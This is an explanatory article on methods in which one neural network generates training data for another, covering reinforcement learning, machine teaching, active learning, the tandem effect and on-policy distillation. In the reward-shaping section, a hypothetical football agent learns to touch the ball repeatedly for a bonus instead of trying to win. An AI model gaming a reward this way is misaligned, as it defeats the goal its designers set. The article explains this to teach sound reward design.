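# Two-network learning: when one network generates training data for another

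## The two roles: a network that generates data and a network that learns from it

Two-network learning is a family of machine learning methods in which one neural network generates training data for another. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image or a sentence, into an output. Training changes the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The network that produces the data is called the generator, and the one that trains on it is called the learner. Researchers then measure the learner's performance. A generator might steer a robot to produce recordings for the learner to train on, or it might write mathematics problems for a language model to solve.

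Engineers use such pairs mostly because good training data is scarce. Robots wear out, laboratory experiments take days, and experts charge for writing worked solutions. A generator can produce data more cheaply, or direct data collection towards situations where there is more to learn. But the learner then depends on a second network, which makes its own mistakes. The damage from those mistakes depends largely on whether the generator supplies only a question, which the real world or a reliable checker then answers, or supplies the answer as well.

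### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Many of these methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, receives a description of its current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment (a game, a simulator, a real kitchen) then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward, which is high when things go well. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and in modern systems that rule is usually a neural network. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

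Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) describes reinforcement learning as learning from a teacher who occasionally indicates whether things are going well but never how to improve them. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind, every example comes with its correct output, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover good outputs by trying them. After a failure, it also has to work out which earlier action was to blame, a problem called credit assignment.

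Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total that the agent should maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The value of a state is the average of this total for an agent that starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action in a state, usually written Q(s, a), is the same average for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards.

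Murphy (2024) gives a small example in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent starts in the middle of a column of five cells and can move up or down. Both end cells finish the game, but only the bottom one gives a reward, of 1. If the discount factor γ is 0, both directions are worth 0, because the reward is more than one step away. If γ is 1, both are worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still turn round and reach the bottom later, so the values don't help it choose. If γ is 0.9, going down is worth 0.9 and going up about 0.73, so choosing the higher value takes the agent along the shorter route.

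An agent starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. One standard method, Q-learning, does so from single steps. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, and the method then moves the old estimate part of the way towards a better one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The reward and the new state come from the environment, but the maximum comes from the agent's current estimates, so even with this basic method the agent learns partly from its own guesses.

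The formula does not depend on who chose the action, so a step is usable whether the action came from a human, an older version of the policy, or a different network. Murphy calls methods with this property off-policy, and methods that need actions from the current policy on-policy. Off-policy data, meaning experience collected by a policy other than the one in training, is one of the main ways a generator's work reaches a learner. The formula permits training on such data, but it is harder to determine whether a network will learn well from it.

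The same property lets an agent reuse its own past experience. Experience replay stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and trains the network on records drawn at random. The deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 system that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, relied on replay. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that replay helps because each record is used in several updates and because random draws reduce the correlation between the examples in any one update.

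Replay cannot help an agent that has never found anything worth storing. In many problems the reward is zero almost everywhere (sparse reward). Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and until its first success every attempt earns zero reward, so it cannot tell better attempts from worse ones.

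The usual simple method of exploration, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. It helps little here, because without any reward nothing pushes the estimates towards the right action. It also tends to produce what Murphy calls "dithering", in which the agent keeps changing course without getting far. One simple improvement is to repeat a random action for several steps before choosing again. In plain Q-learning, if all the estimates start at zero, even the first success changes only the estimate for the last step. The estimate for the step before it changes only when the agent visits that step again or replays it from the stored record, and so on back to the start.

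Designers can add rewards along the way, but these may change what the agent learns to do. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for states, avoids this because the intermediate terms cancel along a route, so the agent gains nothing by returning to the same states. Finding a useful Φ still takes knowledge of the problem. The alternative is to leave the reward alone and change where the agent's experience comes from, which a generator can help with.

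### The loop between generator and learner

Training runs in a cycle. The generator produces something, such as an action or a task. In some designs, something else then responds to it or checks it, such as the physical world, a simulator, a program that runs the learner's code, or a filter that discards doubtful items. The learner updates its weights on the result. Many systems also use the learner's progress to change what the generator produces next. For example, tasks may get harder as the learner improves, or exploration may move away from what the learner already predicts well.

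Schmidhuber used this circular arrangement in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, also from 1990. He connected two recurrent networks, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next and so serves as a memory. A control network chose the actions, and a model network learned to predict the control network's next inputs, including the "pain" and "pleasure" signals that stood in for reward. The model network is what researchers now call a world model, a network that predicts what follows an action, often along with the reward.

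Each network generated training data for the other. The controller's actions determined which events the model trained on, and the model's predictions supplied the error signal that adjusted the controller's weights. In one experiment, a control network of three units, not counting its inputs, had to learn to behave like a flip-flop, a simple one-bit memory, guided only by a pain signal after each wrong output. Of 30 runs, 20 reached an acceptable solution in under a million time steps. Schmidhuber remarked that a supervised network solves the same problem much faster because it is given the direction of improvement, which a reinforcement learner has to discover.

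The two networks could be trained in sequence or in parallel. In the sequential version, the model first trained on random interactions, and its weights then stayed fixed while the controller learned. In the parallel version, both learned at once, which Schmidhuber saw as an advantage because the model could concentrate on the events that the controller actually met. He also listed three risks. A faulty model gives the controller faulty corrections. The model may lose what it has learned about one part of the environment once the controller moves to another. The pair can also fall into "deadlock", in which the controller repeats an action that looks best according to a faulty model, so the model never receives the data on other actions that would expose the fault. As remedies, he proposed adjustable randomness in the controller's actions and, in a first form of artificial curiosity, an additional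 reward wherever the model's prediction failed.

Richard Sutton's Dyna dates from the same year. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* applied one learning procedure to both real steps and "hypothetical" steps from a learned world model. The experiments used tables instead of neural networks, but later systems carried the same division of labour over to networks.

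### Questions and answers

A generator can supply four kinds of material. Everyday life has a counterpart for each.

| What the generator supplies | Everyday example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken in the world | An instructor drives through a roundabout while the pupil watches | The road and the other traffic |
| Imagined experience | A trainee pilot practises in a flight simulator | The simulator's software |
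| Tasks or experiments | A cook suggests leaving the dough overnight to see what happens | The dough, next morning |
| Answers or labels | A girl fills in a worksheet and her younger brother studies her solutions | The girl |

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) divides science into finding answers to given questions and coming up with good questions. It describes the 1990 controller's actions as posing the question "What happens if I do that?", which the model learns to answer. In the paper's own system, a controller designs a small experiment with a yes-or-no outcome, and the environment determines that outcome. The model trains on the record, and the controller earns a reward for outcomes that the model failed to predict. The controller cannot change the result once the experiment is running, so it cannot put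 a false result into the record.

The same division determines whether a generator's mistakes waste effort or teach the learner something false. A driving instructor who takes a pointless detour wastes petrol, but everything the pupil sees on the way is real. Similarly, a cook whose dough collapses overnight loses a loaf but still learns something true about dough. A flight simulator with the wrong stall speed, however, teaches the trainee something false. Nothing inside the simulator reveals the error, and more practice strengthens the wrong habit. The brother who studies a wrong solution is in a similar position.

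A generator of questions can still harm the learner's training. If it never asks about some situations, the learner's data can be entirely true and still badly lopsided, like the lessons of a driving instructor who never drives at night. Poor questions also waste time when each one takes a day in a laboratory, and if the generator keeps asking them, the learner may never reach the rare states that give a reward. Checkers have limits too. Running a piece of code and comparing its output with the expected output shows only that the code works on those inputs.

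The kind of data a network generates does not always determine where the correct answers come from. One network may write a programming task whose solutions are checked by running them, while another writes both the task and a reference answer. Only the second can mark a correct solution wrong, because its reference answer may be wrong. World models are a mixed case because they generate answers themselves but learned to do so from real outcomes. Their answers are probably fairly good for situations close to their training experience and less reliable the further a situation is from it.

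### What counts as two networks

Generator and learner are roles, and a single set of weights can fill both. For example, a language model can write a problem, attempt it, and then train on the result. This is convenient because there is only one model to store and improve, but it weakens any check that relies on the two roles disagreeing. A misconception that affects the problems the model writes will probably affect its solutions too.

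Conversely, a system may contain two networks without having a generator. The most common case is the target network in DQN. The Q-learning formula moves an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate, and if the same weights produce both, every correction also shifts the target. This tends to destabilise training, which typically takes millions of small weight adjustments, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025). DQN therefore computes the target with a second copy of the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that this copy receives the learner's current weights at regular intervals and stays fixed in between.

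The boundary is not completely sharp, because the copy's output is used to calculate the learner's training target. But the copy only supplies the learner's own slightly older estimate of what follows a step that has already happened, in order to keep the target stable. It does not choose actions, simulate events or set tasks.

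## How much a guide can speed up learning

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1, and a lamp lights at every setting at or above a hidden cut-off. A learner has to find the cut-off to within 0.001. Each training example is a setting with a label, "lit" or "dark", and for now every label is correct. How many examples the learner needs depends on who chooses the settings.

### Three ways to find a cut-off

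If the settings are random, the learner can place its estimate at the lowest lit setting so far. The estimate is then off by more than 0.001 only if no example has landed in the strip of width 0.001 just above the true cut-off. One random example misses that strip with probability 0.999, so n examples all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability has to fall to 0.05, which takes ln 20 / 0.001, or about 3,000 examples. Most of them give the learner no new information, because it could already predict their labels.

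A learner that chooses its own settings can do far better by bisection. It tries the middle of the dial, discards the half that cannot contain the cut-off, and repeats this on the remaining half. After 10 tries, the remaining range is 1/1,024 of the dial. This is a form of active learning, in which the learner picks the examples and something else labels them.

A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples. If the cut-off is 0.5, the teacher shows a dark setting at 0.4996 and a lit one at 0.5004, and any learner that fits both is close enough. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison but puts the random case at about 1,000 examples, because it uses the average spacing between examples instead of a 95% guarantee. The gap between taught and random examples grows quickly as the target gets stricter.

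| Who picks the settings | Examples for 0.001 | Examples for 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (95% confidence) | about 3,000 | about 3,000,000 |
| The learner, by bisection | about 10 | about 20 |
| A teacher who knows the cut-off | 2 | 2 |

No method that relies on yes-or-no answers alone can find the cut-off with much fewer than 10 answers. Singling out one of 1,000 positions takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, and each answer carries at most one bit. The teacher needs fewer than 10 answers because its choice of settings also carries information. Only someone who knew roughly where the cut-off was would have picked those two settings.

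### When the guide is wrong

Now suppose the teacher wrongly puts the cut-off at 0.6. If it also supplies the labels, it marks 0.5996 as dark and 0.6004 as lit. The learner settles near 0.6 and mislabels a tenth of the dial. More examples from the same teacher only bring the learner's estimate closer to 0.6.

If the teacher only picks the settings and the learner tries them on the real dial, the lamp lights both times. The learner now knows that the cut-off is below 0.5996 and can find it by bisection in 10 more questions. The bad advice has raised the total from 10 questions to 12. If the teacher had been right, the first two questions would have been enough to find the cut-off. When trying a setting takes little effort, checking the teacher's suggestions keeps the full benefit of a good teacher and limits the harm from a bad one.

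A rough guess can help too. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) analyses a search that starts at the guess, moves away in steps of doubling size until it has passed the target, and then bisects. If the guess is off by e positions, the search takes at most about 2 log₂ e comparisons. On a dial with 1,000 positions, that limit is about 6 comparisons for a guess that is off by 8, 13 for the guess of 0.6, which is off by 100, and 20 for the worst possible guess.

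Mistakes do more harm when the learner has to act before it can check. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii illustrate this with a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them, but doesn't know how many days she will ski. Say the skis cost $20. If she rents for 20 days and then buys, she never pays more than twice the lowest possible amount. But if she trusts a forecast of 5 days, keeps renting and ends up skiing for 100, she pays $100 instead of $20. She can also trust the forecast partly, for example by buying after 40 days instead of never. She then pays at most three times the lowest possible amount, but when a forecast is right, she saves less than if she had trusted it fully.

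### What a perfect teacher can save

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define a general measure of how many examples a teacher needs. Let C be the set of rules that might be true. A teaching sequence for a rule c is a list of correctly labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension of C is the length of the shortest such list for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

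TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

The teacher's list of examples must work for every learner that only accepts rules consistent with those examples. This condition stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in advance, such as letting the first example stand for the rule. For a cut-off on a dial with a fixed number of positions, the teaching dimension is 2. For a rectangle on a grid, it is 6, made up of two opposite corners and one point just outside each side.

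Some rules take many demonstrations to teach, even when the teacher knows them perfectly. Suppose at most one of 1,000 switches is broken. A teacher can show that switch 7 is broken by demonstrating it alone, but showing that they all work takes all 1,000 demonstrations, because each rules out only one alternative. Goldman and Kearns also prove that a learner that must identify the rule exactly by asking its own questions needs, in the worst case, at least as many questions as the teaching dimension. A perfect teacher can save the difference between these two numbers, which is zero for the switches but large for the dial, where it grows with precision.

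Zhu and colleagues define machine teaching as the search for a small training set that leads a particular learner to a chosen target. This usually requires the teacher to know how the learner learns. For example, suppose the true slope of a line is 2, and a learner fits y = θx with a penalty of weight 1 that pulls the slope θ towards zero. If the teacher shows the true example x = 1, y = 2, the learner arrives at a slope of 1. To teach a slope of 2 using x = 1, the teacher has to show y = 4, which is false. The best data for a learner can therefore be false. An attacker who plants misleading examples solves the same mathematical problem with a different target.

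A teacher can also be wrong about the learner. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) study a learner that starts with some degree of belief in each rule and lowers it whenever an example contradicts the rule. If the teacher misjudges the starting beliefs by up to 20% in either direction, a target error of 1% becomes at most 1.5%. If it misjudges how strongly the learner reacts to each example, the learner ends up wrong at least half the time on some problems. In their experiments, these errors arose mainly because the teacher misjudged when to stop. They suggest measuring the learner's progress, much as some later systems choose tasks by the learner's success rate.

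### When good questions are hard to find

Bisection is fast because every answer rules out half of what is left, but many problems don't allow this. Suppose the lamp lights only within a strip 0.002 wide, at an unknown place on the dial. Each "dark" answer then rules out very little, and it may take about 500 questions to get the first "lit". *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses intervals like this to show that even complete freedom to choose questions does not guarantee an exponential speed-up.

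A hint helps a lot here. If a guide names one setting inside the strip, the learner can confirm it with one question and find both ends with about 20 more. A wrong hint wastes only one question. Sparse reward creates the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, so a guide is probably most useful in problems like this.

The number of questions a learner needs also depends on whether it can invent them or has to pick them from a list. Wang and Dughmi consider a problem equivalent to learning which settings of two dials light a lamp. The possible settings form a square, and the lamp lights on one side of a straight line across it. If the list contains only points along a curve, a line can separate any single point from all the others, so the learner may have to test them one by one. A learner that can also test points away from the curve can narrow down the line's position by a form of bisection.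 The number of questions then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed. However, invented questions can be unnatural or hard to interpret, and people may be unable to answer them.

Unreliable answers reduce the advantage of choosing questions. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives the rates for problems in which even the best rule has an error rate of ν. To get within ε of that error rate, where ε is much smaller than ν, a learner needs a number of random examples proportional to ν/ε². With well-chosen questions, the number can be proportional to ν²/ε². If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, good questions therefore reduce the number needed by a factor of about 10, instead of the exponential reduction possible with reliable answers.

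Dasgupta also describes how choosing its own questions can mislead a learner even when every answer is correct. In the example, most of the data lie in two large groups at the ends of a line, with two small groups between them. The first random sample misses one of the small groups. The learner then queries only points near its current cut-off, which lies in the other small group, so it never queries the group it missed. Its error stays at 5% however many points it queries, although the best cut-off has an error of 2.5%. One remedy is to keep track of every cut-off that is still plausible and query points where they disagree.

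### What generated data cannot add

A generator may have no more information than the learner. Suppose 100 random examples have narrowed the cut-off to somewhere between 0.49 and 0.51. A second network trained on the same 100 examples could produce a million more, but its labels between 0.49 and 0.51 would be guesses. Training on those guesses would make the learner more confident without giving it any new information about the cut-off.

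The data-processing inequality states this limit exactly. Let X be the truth, D the data, and Z anything that a computer calculates from D, with or without random numbers. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to loops in which a model trains on its own output. If an outside signal S also enters the loop, such as a test result, the limit rises to

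I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where the second term is what S reveals about X beyond what D already did. In the dial example, one real test at 0.50 adds about one bit. The million generated examples add nothing.

Generated data can still improve an estimate by smoothing out random variation in a small sample. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) proves that, when the generator trains on the same data, any benefit to the estimate must come from bias such as this smoothing, not from extra information. The bias helps when the generator's assumptions suit the problem.

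### What computation can add

The data-processing inequality sets no limit on how much use a learner makes of the information it already has. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and no human games. The rules decide who wins, so by Li and colleagues' definition they are an outside signal. But they fit into a very short program, while the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory misses this difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation, who could work out perfect play from the rules alone.

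Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset. To define it, the dataset is written as a compressed message containing a program P that captures the patterns, followed by the details that P fails to predict. Among programs that run within the learner's time limit T, let P* be the one that makes the whole message shortest on average. The length of P* is the epiplexity. The length of the remaining details, which look random to that learner, is the time-bounded entropy. A string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity because it has no pattern to describe, and an endless repetition of 01 has little because its pattern is trivial.

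Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, using rows of 64 cells that turn on or off step by step according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict each row after 48 steps. With rule 15, they soon predicted almost perfectly and had little left to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned much more structure. The three rules are equally simple to write down and take the same computation to run, so neither the computation used to generate data nor the data's apparent complexity shows how much a model will learn from it. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about models that write their own training data, which should be neither too easy nor too hard for the current learner.

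High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure in the data is useful for a particular task, and training on that data uses computation that could go to other training. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports tests of a training phase on synthetic data before the usual training on text. The extra phase could help when it was added to a small amount of text training. With total computation held equal, training only on text did at least as well in every setting, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

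In reinforcement learning, a world model can use extra computation to help an agent learn more from old data, even though experience replay already gives the agent an accurate record of what happened. One way to estimate action values is to find the world models that fit the data and calculate the values from those models. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in deterministic environments with known rewards, this method never leaves more candidate value functions than fitting the values to the data directly. It often leaves fewer. A model that is just a lookup table gives no gain, because it assumes nothing about steps the agent has not seen.

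One illustrative experiment used mazes of nine cells. The training data covered every move in mazes with one wall, but only some moves in mazes with two. When the two-wall data showed only the path to the goal, a DQN trained directly on the data failed, but one trained on a world model's predictions succeeded. When it covered only the cell furthest from the goal, the DQN needed imagined sequences of 10 steps, because single steps added nothing new. With no two-wall data, every version failed. The world model helped because it carried over the simple rule that a move works unless a wall is in the way.

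### Generators that know something else

A generator can also bring in real information if it trained on other data or has a correct assumption built in. This makes some results with language models hard to interpret. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a small model on 200 million tokens of web text plus rewritten versions of the same documents. With 32 rewrites per document, the model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting generated explanations into the documents instead raised that figure to 1.80. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, rewarded their generators for staying faithful to the source. Their rewrites matched 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as repeating the originals did.

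In both cases, though, the generator had already trained on far more text than the learner. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Yu and Xiong started from OLMo2-1B-Instruct. A rewrite can be faithful to its source and still reflect what the generator learned elsewhere, for instance in how it explains a term. Kim and colleagues argue that this earlier training does not fully explain the gain, partly because more capable learners benefited more from the rewrites. A cleaner test would train the generator on the learner's 200 million tokens alone, but models trained on so little text cannot reliably follow an instruction to rewrite a document. Nobody can yet tell how much of the gain comes from extra computation and how much from the generator's earlier training.

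## Learning from experience that another network collected

An expert driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so an accurate recording of an hour of their driving shows almost nothing about what to do when the car drifts towards the verge. Unlike the expert, a beginner needs that information, because beginners drift.

Networks have the same difficulty when a generator chooses the actions and the environment determines the results. The records are all accurate, but the learner makes its own mistakes, which lead to situations that the generator's data barely covers.

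### Reweighting another policy's data

With off-policy data, the policy that chose the actions (the behaviour policy) differs from the one to evaluate or improve (the target policy). The textbook correction multiplies each record's contribution by an importance weight:

ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy. Actions that the target policy would take more often than the behaviour policy count for more.

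Suppose a machine has two buttons. The right button always gives a reward of 1, and the left button gives nothing. The behaviour policy presses the right button 1% of the time and the target policy presses it 90% of the time, so the target policy's true value is 0.9. Each recorded press of the right button gets a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90. Over a very long record, the weighted average reward approaches the true value, since 1% of 90 is 0.9. But a record of 50 presses has a 60% chance of containing no presses of the right button, which gives an estimate of 0. If it contains one, the estimate is 90/50 = 1.8, twice the true value. Over a sequence of steps the weights multiply, so three presses of the right button in a row get a weight of 90³, or 729,000.

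Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues ran into this problem in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), where one policy learned from another's exploration. Some of the sharp drops in the learner's performance seemed to coincide with unstable weights, and a method that caps the weights gave similar results.

One-step Q-learning does not need such weights, because its formula does not depend on which network chose the action. The difficulty is instead that the learner has to estimate the best next action itself.

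### Values for actions that nobody tried

For some state, the data might contain 1,000 records of braking, which is worth 1, and none of swerving, which is really worth −5. The network still outputs a value for swerving. If that value happens to be 1.5, the maximum in the Q-learning formula selects it, and training passes the error back to earlier states.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. An agent that collects its own data would try swerving, see the result and lower its estimate, but a learner that only has another agent's data can't make that correction. The most obvious cause is that some actions are missing from the data. The data may also contain too few examples of a random outcome to show how likely it is. In addition, training gives most weight to situations that are common in the data,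 which the learner may rarely encounter.

One experiment tested this on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. It used an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their values. A learner with no access to the robot trained on one of three kinds of data: the whole record of another agent's noisy training, the same data another agent was learning from at the time, or a million steps by a trained expert. In all three cases, the learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data. With the expert's data, it soon preferred actions that the expert never took, because it overestimated their values.

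Their remedy restricts the learner to actions that resemble those in the data. For small deterministic environments, they prove that this kind of Q-learning does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later compared methods on Atari video games, with data from a single policy. The existing methods did worse than both that policy and a DQN that collected its own data by playing. A version of the restricted method did better than all the existing methods.

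### The tandem experiments

The most puzzling case is when two agents learn from the same stream, because one of them does learn well from the data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this case in detail in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They were inspired by a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

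Ostrovski and colleagues paired two Double-DQN agents in the same way. Double-DQN is a variant of DQN that picks the best next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the older copy. The active agent played the game, and both agents trained on the records of its play, in the same batches and order. Their networks differed only in their random starting weights. The agents trained for 200 million steps on each of 57 Atari games, and each was regularly tested playing alone.

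The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, and the authors named this failure the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in over 75% of states, averaged across the games. They tended to give similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, and less similar values to the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

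The failure occurs even when both networks start with the same weights. In a "forked" version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent, froze it, and made a copy. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy started as a good player and its data came from the same policy it started with, yet its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

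The team tested three explanations, mostly on four games. The first was bootstrapping, in which the network trains towards targets that contain its own estimates, so its errors compound. The second was that the data poorly covered actions the active agent rarely took. The third was function approximation, in which the network has to generalise from the records it has and may do so wrongly.

| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | What happened to the passive agent |
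|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | It trained towards the active agent's targets | It stopped overestimating, but the gap shrank only a little |
| Data coverage | The active agent took more random actions | It came much closer to the active agent |
| Data coverage | It trained on a larger stock of past records | It mostly fell behind later instead of not at all |
| Function approximation | It used the active agent's layers and trained only the last one itself | It did about as well as the active agent |

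A further test removed bootstrapping. The copy in the forked version learned to predict the total rewards that actually followed each recorded action, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its prediction error on the data fell as expected, but the performance of a policy that picked the action with the highest prediction still collapsed. The predictions were accurate only for common actions, and picking the highest prediction tends to select the rare action whose value is most overestimated. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so the problem was not that it learned too slowly.

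Bootstrapping therefore worsens the problem but doesn't cause it. The cause appears to be poor coverage combined with faulty generalisation. The effect of network size is less clear because the paper's main text reports a smaller gap for wider networks and a larger one for deeper networks, while its appendix reports the opposite.

The gap narrowed substantially when the passive agent also played and 10–20% of its training data came from its own games. The gap disappeared when half of the data came from its own games. With even a little of its own experience, a learner can find out what happens when it acts on its mistaken estimates.

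Later work confirmed the effect on a larger scale and showed that the remedy has limits. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained agents in groups of ten, where each agent produced a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. In most of the 55 Atari games tested, the individual agents did worse than a single agent trained alone with the same total amount of data. This loss had gone unnoticed partly because the groups in earlier studies usually voted on each action, which often made up for it.

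To find the reason, Lin and colleagues repeated the tandem experiment with a passive agent that played 10% of the games, and it still fell well behind its active partner. This suggests that a tenth is often too little, which is consistent with the earlier result, where the gap narrowed but did not close. Keeping more records helped in some simulated robot tasks but made little difference in most of the Atari games they tested. Training each network to predict the other agents' values as well as its own helped more consistently. In one simulated humanoid task, it cut the shortfall from roughly 3,000 points to about 500.

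Variety in the data probably also helps. The agents in the groups of ten did better than the passive agent in the pair, even though their data came from more policies unlike their own. Ostrovski and colleagues similarly attributed other researchers' good results with fixed Atari data to the size of the dataset, since those learners had all 200 million steps instead of the most recent million.

### Correcting a learner in its own states

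Imitation learning has the same problem in a simpler form. The learner ignores rewards and copies an expert's action in each state. Suppose it picks the wrong action with probability ε in states that the expert visits, and a task takes T steps. A mistake can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy and may get every remaining step wrong. The learner has T chances to make that first mistake, which can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε.

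With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound T²ε is 100, which allows a mistake at every step. The exact average is about 37 mistakes in 100 steps if the learner never recovers from its first mistake. If its error rate stayed at 1% in every state it reached, it would average one mistake (Tε = 1).

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011 to get closer to that lower figure. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then acts on its own. The expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached. The learner trains again with these examples added to its training data, and the cycle repeats.

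The bound of about Tε holds only if the learner can reach a low error rate on this growing mixture of states and can recover from single mistakes. If one wrong step takes the car off a cliff, later advice is useless. With DAgger, the learner's behaviour now determines which states the expert labels, and the learner trains directly on any wrong labels the expert gives.

### On-policy distillation of language models

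Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. A language model writes one token at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. In offline distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. When the student later generates its own text, an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training data, as also happens in imitation learning.

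On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to this problem. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) states the quantity to minimise, which in simplified notation is

L = average of (1/N) Σ D(Tᵢ, Sᵢ)

The sum runs over the N tokens of the student's answer. Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i, given what the student has written so far, and D measures how far apart they are. The average is over questions and the student's answers to them.

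The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a finished answer would because, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they also rate the tokens that the student did not choose. The passive Atari agent lacked this kind of information. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained that agent to copy the active network's values for every action, tried or not, the gap shrank greatly and in some games closed. Learning from the teacher's probabilities requires access to all of them, and the teacher has to process the student's text during training.

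By late 2026, researchers were also using the method earlier in training. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages from its training text for up to 512 tokens, and a frozen teacher rates 16 candidate tokens at each position. Nothing checks whether the continuation is correct, so the student depends on the teacher's ratings. By contrast, according to *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), methods in which a model teaches itself typically give the teaching copy extra information, such as a verified answer.

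Letting the student choose the states can make the teacher's guidance less reliable. Suppose the student writes "17 × 6 = 92, so the total is". A good teacher would rarely have written 92, and it must now predict the next token in a situation that was rare in its training. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* that the teacher's guidance on such texts can become noisy or misleading and can lead the student into habits such as repetition.

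One proposal is to generate the text from a mixture of the two models, which raises each model's probability for a token to a power, multiplies the two, and rescales the result. With both powers set to one half, a token with a probability of 0.64 for the student and 0.01 for the teacher gets √(0.64 × 0.01) = 0.08 before rescaling. The text stays close to the student's own writing but avoids most of what the teacher would almost never write. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) keeps the student's texts and adds some of the teacher's. It picks a correct teacher text where possible, preferably the one closest to the student's own, and supplies the true answer if all the teacher's attempts were wrong.

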